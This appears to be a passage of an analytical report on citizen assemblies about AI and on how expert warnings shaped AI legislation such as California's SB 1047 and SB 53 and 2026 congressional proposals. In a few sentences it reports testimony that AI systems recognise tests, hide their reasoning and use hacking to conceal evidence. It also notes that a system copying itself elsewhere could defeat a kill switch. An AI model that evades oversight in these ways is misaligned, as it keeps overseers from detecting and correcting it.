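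The government had promised only to publish a response to the debate. In March 2004 it announced that the science supported neither a general ban nor general approval, and that it would decide crop by crop. It agreed in principle to one variety of GM maize, and opposed the beet and oilseed rape that had harmed wildlife in field trials. The manufacturer withdrew the maize within weeks, blaming the conditions attached to its approval. Opponents of GM crops got most of what they wanted, but largely because of the trials and the manufacturer's decision, and it is hard to identify any part of the policy that the debate changed.

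### Panels on AI

Most organisers of citizen panels now invite people at random and then draw lots among those who accept, usually ending up with 30 to 200 members, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). Because people choose whether to accept, a panel can still overrepresent those who care most about the topic.

The pool of potential participants in a November 2025 Swiss assembly on AI shrank at each stage of recruitment. According to *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people it contacted, 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 offered to give up four days, and 40 took part.

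| Group | Number | University education | Clearly right-wing (8–10 on a 0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Volunteered for four days | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

The organisers used a weighted lottery, which gave under-represented groups a better chance of selection. This corrected the surplus of graduates, who made up a smaller share of the panel than of the people who answered the questionnaire. But organisers can weight only for what they have measured, and nobody knows how the 90% who never replied felt about AI. The panel was also small. Even with a perfectly random sample of 40 people, a vote would have had a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

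The assembly's proposals included a federal AI office, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, an independent body to audit AI practices, and a label for work made by humans. It also asked for secure funding for AI research, and its example was the university that had organised the assembly. Marcel Salathé, from the centre, had given the introductory talk. In the exit survey, members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may have been right, but a panel can't easily notice what a speaker leaves out, so the rating is weak evidence that the briefing was balanced. An organiser with no stake in the outcome would have been a safer choice.

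Members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the beginning. This may be because they learned something reassuring, or because they had spent four friendly days at an AI centre. A comparison group would help separate changes caused by the panel from changes caused by the news. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 exercise in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that help make decisions about people. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people.

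AI companies have paid for some of the largest exercises. CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a 2023 forum in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed Meta's chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in November 2025, in a project with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. These participants preferred to keep agents to low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action.

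Academics and civil society groups vetted the briefing material for balance, which answers one objection to company sponsorship, but they had less power over the choice of subject. Participants in a forum on how to deploy agents aren't asked whether companies should stop building them. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* raises the same issue about a citizen jury on AI in energy systems. It examines how the method itself affected what the jurors could imagine and decide.

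Deliberation changes some opinions more than others. On vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for public discussion of policy, participants debated five statements about AI that had divided people online. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that opinions converged overall, but that only 30% of participants changed their view on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. Many people had presumably made up their minds about the role of the state, which this question concerns, long before they heard of AI.

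Panels have the clearest route to policy when the body seeking advice can also act on it. Snohomish County in Washington state asked 40 randomly selected residents to consider how the county government should use AI. Over three weekends, they approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Like the council in Cambridge, the county can adopt such advice on its own. The Swiss assembly had no such sponsor. Two members of the national parliament spoke to it, but no government had promised to answer its proposals.

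Companies can ignore citizens as easily as governments can. In 2023 Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans, and in some areas its answers were less biased than the standard model's. But Landemore complains that a small internal team, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026.

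Such exercises also stay rare because they take a lot of time and money. Members of the Snohomish assembly spent over 1,000 hours on it in total, about 25 hours each. DemocracyNext, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, concedes that they are slow, expensive and hard to run on a large scale. It warns that using AI to make them cheaper could undermine the purpose of having people deliberate together.

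### California's online consultation

The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) set out a two-stage plan for consulting residents about AI. Any resident could first sign up online, describe how AI was affecting their work, and suggest what the state should do. A smaller group, meant to resemble the state's workforce, would then discuss the ideas live.

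The online stage ran from 7 May to 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Engaged California's *What we heard* reports over 2,700 participants in total, or roughly one Californian in 14,000. That is enough people for collecting ideas, but their number does not make them representative of Californians. The programme's director acknowledged to Government Technology that the insights depend on how well the state publicises the consultation. The state also used AI to sort the comments, so participants had to trust that the software had not dropped or distorted minority views.

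The questionnaire was about work and the economy, but the most popular themes were broader. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that participants wanted the state to hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules on where and how people can use AI safely. An open question evidently let them raise other subjects, which might have been harder on a panel with a fixed agenda.

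Online consultations are also easy to flood. Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, reports that Southern California's air pollution authority received at least 20,000 AI-generated comments, which seem to have helped persuade it to drop a plan to phase out gas appliances. A state senator responded with a bill to exclude AI systems from the legal definition of "member of the public". It would be hard to enforce, because officials would still have to work out which comments came from people. A panel drawn from postal addresses largely avoids this problem, because each member has to attend.

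The Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* promised Californians that the programme was "not just another comment box that disappears into the void". Governor Gavin Newsom released the results in October 2026, but committed only to letting them help guide policy. The California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026) proposed making the programme permanent, restricting the role of outside funders and involving the legislature in choosing topics, which may make the results harder for legislators to ignore.

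### Could a panel judge catastrophic risk?

No randomly selected panel appears to have focused mainly on AI catastrophe. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* records a discussion group whose members brought up superintelligence, but they had chosen to attend rather than being randomly selected. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* asked the public which AI risks mattered most to them, but did not focus on catastrophe.

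AI safety may not come up in a citizen assembly unless organisers raise it. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, predicted that it would not arise as a concern in most assemblies. The Swiss assembly fits this prediction fairly well. Although 63% of respondents to the survey beforehand were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, the assembly's detailed proposals dealt with jobs, copyright, education and cybercrime. Its preamble did call for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. The main topics listed for the introductory sessions included how AI works, the resources it needs and digital sovereignty, but not loss of control. Another possible explanation is that members thought about the danger and decided that Switzerland could do little about it.

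Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a worldwide assembly to consider the pace of frontier AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, but will go after a hare if they expect another hunter to leave. Companies and countries might likewise prefer a shared slowdown and still race because they don't trust each other. Landemore and Tang think the remedy is independent inspection combined with a witness all sides find credible, and they propose a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

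A group of citizens with no stake in the AI race might well be more credible than a company or a rival government in vouching that others are slowing down. But the argument works only if the competitors prefer a shared slowdown to leading. A government that would rather lead has no reason to stop, however trustworthy the citizens are. Inspectors would also have to do the technical work, because citizens chosen by lot can't check what a company is training.

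*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes a similar division of labour, arguing that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear and poorly suited to diagnosing an urgent technical incident. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If a panel decided that AI's benefits justified a risk of at most 0.1%, both estimates would exceed that limit, and legislators could act without knowing which group was right. If the limit were 1%, they would still need to know, because only the experts' estimate would exceed it.

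The public's estimates of extinction risk varied enormously depending on whether researchers asked for percentages or odds. The level of risk that the panel considers tolerable could depend on the format just as much. Organisers could ask members for their limit in both formats and have them explain any difference before they vote.

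## How expert warnings have fared in AI lawmaking

Lawmakers who hear specialists warn of catastrophe from AI have argued over what AI companies should have to do. No legislature has set a tolerable level of extinction risk from AI. In 2024, California's legislature debated what to require of companies under SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener that covered the largest AI models.

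### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down completely. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) quotes one of the bill's main duties, to "take reasonable care" to keep models from posing unreasonable risks of "critical harms", including mass deaths from biological weapons or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks. Outside auditors would have checked developers every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

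Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, but they disagreed about the bill. Hinton and Bengio signed a letter calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the existential risk that motivated the bill was an illusion.

Two other leading researchers, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, also opposed the bill. Li feared that developers would stop sharing their models openly if they could be held responsible for what other people did with them, and that universities would suffer. Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, as they regulate blenders and guided bombs but not the electric motors inside them.

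The famous scientists were split almost evenly over the bill, but they were not all answering the same question. LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Bengio about how likely a catastrophe was, which is at least partly a question about how AI works. Li and Ng were mostly predicting how the law would affect start-ups and universities, a subject on which an economist might know more. Someone could accept Hinton's view of the danger and still agree with Li about the bill. Li also warned that the shutdown requirement would threaten openly shared models, but by the time she published her criticism, Wiener had already limited the requirement to copies that the developer still controlled.

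Supporters of the bill could point to its opponents' interests. Meta gave its models away for anyone to download, and Li's start-up had money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, although several of those companies opposed it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) attributes the veto to his opposition to standards based only on a model's size and computing power. In his veto message he wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, which suggests that the bill covered too little. He also wrote that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which suggests that it covered too much. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe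 before acting, so the veto was not a rejection of the scientists' warnings, and he had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month.

### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of academics would help the state develop better rules. He gave a leading role to Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, but the group also sought comments from the bill's supporters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both signed the letter supporting SB 1047, among the reviewers of its March 2025 draft. The final version, published in June, took no position on any particular bill. Wiener used it to expand a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

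| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices | Yes | Recommended | Yes, with a report on each new model |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Recommended | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protect staff who raise concerns | Employees and contractors | Recommended | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks |
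| Outside evaluation | Yearly audits | Recommended | No audits, but large developers must say how far outsiders took part |
| Legal protection for independent researchers who test models | No | Recommended | No |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Advised against relying on computing power alone | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
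| Duty to prevent critical harms, and ability to shut models down | Yes | Not proposed | No |

SB 53 clearly adopted three of the working group's recommendations: publishing safety practices, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. All three had already been in SB 1047. The group also recommended legal protection for independent researchers, which was in neither bill. This suggests that the report mattered more as support for some of Wiener's earlier ideas than as a source of new ones. It still seems to have had some influence, because SB 53 began in January 2025 as a much smaller bill, and Wiener added the publishing and reporting duties within weeks of the final report. His July version also required audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before the final vote.

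SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, despite Newsom's complaint about judging models by size. The new revenue test may have met part of his objection, and he may have cared less about a crude threshold once it carried lighter duties. Under SB 1047, a company whose model cost $200 million in computing could have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation that caused harm. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

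Most of the surviving provisions require companies to disclose information, and very few require them to prevent harm. When experts disagree about the size of a risk, disclosure is easier to agree on than prevention. A legislator who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10% can both want to know what companies find when they test their models, but only the second is likely to think an expensive duty of care worthwhile. Disclosure also costs companies little, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so industry preferences could explain this pattern too.

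Ideas from failed bills can return in later laws. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that an Illinois law of July 2026 requires large developers to have yearly outside audits of catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. In September 2026, California passed a scheme to certify independent evaluators, but no company has to use one.

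### Warnings from inside Anthropic

Congress had passed nothing comparable by 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned online that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had worked there for only four months and gave up his equity when he left. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone. Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause extinction within a few years.

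Coxon gave up equity, which made his sincerity easier to believe and gives his warning more weight. But his main claim was about what his colleagues thought, and support from a few of them doesn't show how many others agreed. The word "could" also doesn't specify a probability, since people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both use it.

Bernie Sanders had arranged a one-hour private briefing for senators for 16 September. Stan noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. This kept out speakers with products to sell, but the three invited speakers, Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, did not include a prominent sceptic either. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, made a consequential mistake by holding much of the Senate's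 AI work behind closed doors in 2023. Their objection applies equally to Sanders's briefing, because outside specialists can't correct claims they never hear.

Daniel Kokotajlo testified on 30 September to a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley. He had worked on forecasting at OpenAI and resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) put the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He warned that people would then depend on AI systems to explain what other AI systems were doing. He also argued that misbehaviour is becoming harder to detect, because the systems increasingly recognise tests, their written reasoning reveals less, and they are becoming good enough at hacking to hide evidence.

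He recommended much more openness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, with six days on the premises. He also recommended moving computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for research and development, and gave 10% as an example of a lower share.

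Kokotajlo's testimony gave senators more to check than Coxon's post did. Their staff could ask OpenAI how long METR's visit had lasted, and anyone can check the forecast after 2028. Neither check would establish that automated research leads to disaster. That claim still depends on his judgement about systems that don't exist yet.

### How members of Congress explained their reactions

Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but they included Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican who wanted a special session on AI. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said lawmakers needed to "act urgently", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the two senators' AI bill,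 as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Other members thought the industry had something to gain from its warnings. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican who had been a research scientist and founded a software company, said that any executive predicting doom could stop work at their own company, "so there's something else going on there". Brad Knott, a North Carolina Republican, suspected large companies of wanting regulation to suppress competitors. Prior (2026) reported these reactions in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*. Some on the left shared this suspicion. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast.

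An executive can sincerely want a shared slowdown and still be unwilling to stop alone, so Downing's argument is weaker than it sounds. Knott's is stronger, because a law can protect both the public and large companies. Neither objection applies well to Coxon, because he had given up his stake in Anthropic.

A few Republicans doubted their own or Congress's ability to deal with AI. Ralph Norman of South Carolina called the subject too complex when asked whether Congress should act by the end of the year. Jimmy Patronis of Florida said AI needed a kill switch but doubted that Congress had the expertise to direct a new technology. President Trump called AI's threat to humanity a hoax. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House AI task force, thought Trump was objecting to excessive regulation. Obernolte wanted action soon because of recent "warning shots".

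One senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Someone who has heard many such predictions fail can reasonably doubt new ones, but anyone who always applies this rule will dismiss every warning of catastrophe, whatever the evidence. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI because it would spare the lawmaker's own staff from learning the subject. A legislator's support for a proposal is therefore a poor guide to whether they believed the warning that preceded it.

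### Where the proposals stood in early December

By early December 2026 none of the main proposals had become law, and Congress had not created the new committee.

| Proposal | What it would do | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Select or joint committee on AI | Give one group of members the staff and time to specialise | Under discussion for the next Congress |
| Kill-switch bill (Ted Lieu, Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, Republican) | Require developers to build in a shutdown that a person can activate | In committee |
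| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Greg Casar) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new department sets rules | Introduced, but not law |

A select committee gained the most support among senators. Ruben Gallego had proposed one within days of Coxon's post, and Ben Ray Luján called for one at the end of the month (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After Democrats won both houses in November, AI became an issue in the contest to lead the party in the Senate. A letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office asked the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to consider a select committee and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). That ban would come close to Kokotajlo's second recommendation. Van Hollen responded with a plan for a joint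 committee of both houses and compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

The kill-switch bill revives an idea from SB 1047. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that the bill was among the AI bills waiting in committee in December. A shutdown requirement is easy to explain and support, but it is less clear what it would achieve against the danger Kokotajlo described, since a switch helps only if people notice that something is wrong and the system has not copied itself elsewhere.

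The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act follows the warnings most closely. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Under the bill, individual violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, also feared superintelligence and praised the sponsors, but did not support the bill, preferring a more measured approach (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

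The bill would also leave much to expert judgement. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's best models already do this on many tests, so depending on how strictly officials read the definition, they might ban systems that millions of people use or wait for something far more capable. The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities such as deceiving people, and Kokotajlo told senators that current systems sometimes hide what they are doing. A board of AI experts would advise the new department on such questions.

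All unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will then control both houses and can compel witnesses to testify. Passing laws will be harder, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate. Hickenlooper wrote that the party could hold as many as 56 seats, in which case it would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes if every senator voted, or 11 Republicans, as well as two-thirds of the House. Either house can set up its own select committee without the president's signature, so the committee proposal has a much easier path than the ban.

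### How party divisions enter AI policy

State legislatures offer some evidence of when AI bills divide the parties. Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, who ran the email experiment on legislative offices, and the political scientist Robin Jacobson surveyed 129 legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Their paper, *How New Issues Become Polarized*, reports that 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more AI capacity and expertise.

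The parties thus seemed to agree that AI needed attention but not on how much government should be involved. The evidence for agreement is fairly weak. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, none of them from California, and a survey of roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans could easily miss a ten-point difference between the parties.

The researchers also studied how three states passed AI laws.

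| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Open software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Tell job applicants when AI reviews their video interviews, and get their consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Report applicants' race if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Test insurers' use of AI for discrimination | Party line |
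| Colorado, 2022 | Pause new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Republicans divided |

In Idaho the bill's sponsor first wanted proof that the software was free of bias, but opponents disputed whether racial bias was a problem. He dropped the requirement and argued for transparency alone, and nobody voted against the bill. The trade group for companies that sell bail insurance had helped draft it. The group had a commercial reason to want the software regulated, because it could have led courts to release more people without bail. Legislators who suspected AI companies' motives in 2026 had good precedents, although the industry with a stake in the Idaho bill was one that AI threatened.

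The two Colorado laws show how witnesses might affect votes. In 2021 ten insurance associations opposed the insurance bill, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and it won more Republican votes. The academics may have reassured Republicans, but industry opposition also differed. Insurers were united against the first bill, while the people who used facial recognition were divided over the second. Either difference could explain the votes. The researchers also looked only at bills that became law, so they would have missed any that failed because the parties disagreed.

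Human extinction is not traditionally either party's issue, which may be why Luna and Obernolte sounded much like Democrats in September 2026. The remedies are more divisive. A kill switch requires little government involvement, and a Republican co-sponsored it, but a new cabinet department conflicts with many Republicans' views on the size of government, whatever they think of AI. Trump's remark about a hoax also gave Republican voters a cue that did not exist when the researchers ran their survey.

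### Other explanations for what passed

Party control can't explain why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 became law, because Democrats controlled California throughout and the same governor considered both bills. It explains more in Washington, where Republican leaders controlled what came to a vote in 2026 and showed little interest in broad AI regulation.

Lobbying probably affected the content of California's law. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and SB 53 leaves out the duties that would have cost companies most. But Newsom might have weakened the rules because he found Li's arguments convincing. The law would look much the same either way, so people outside his office can't easily tell whether he gave in to the companies or agreed with them.

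California's governor had to decide on SB 1047 by a set deadline, while Congress had no such deadline. When Coxon spoke, the House had only four working days left before the election, and many Democrats were already describing AI as a task for 2027.

Voters had also been pressing for action before Coxon resigned. In June, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) linked a series of new bills to public concern, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as divided over whether to compromise with Republicans or pursue sweeping rules. In November, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Hickok and Rotenberg. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the result could include voters angry about electricity bills as well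 as those afraid of extinction.

Incidents may have persuaded some legislators more than any expert did. Obernolte's "warning shots" were things AI systems had done, not predictions. Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wanted federal standards that would let organisations identify every AI agent on their networks and cut off suspicious ones. Their bill directly addresses break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, which suggests that such incidents prompted it. The superintelligence ban, by contrast, responds to a danger that nobody has yet seen. But incidents and warnings did not act separately, since Kokotajlo used the break-in as evidence for his larger fear.

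These two episodes can't show whether expert warnings caused any law or bill, or how much they contributed. Nobody knows what Newsom would have signed, or what Sanders and Casar would have proposed, if the scientists had kept quiet. There are at least six possible causes: warnings, lobbying, party control, the calendar, public opinion and incidents. If each is simply present or absent in each episode, only four patterns are possible across the two, so at least two causes must share a pattern and can't be told apart. Both episodes are also famous because the warnings were widely publicized. A fair test would include little-publicized warnings, both those that changed a law and those that didn't.

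Illinois enacted its audit requirement two months before Coxon's post, so the post can't have caused it. The kill-switch bill was ready within three days of the post, which suggests that Lieu and Moran had already been working on it. Coxon's warning may have helped them get attention for the bill, but it had not yet come to a vote.
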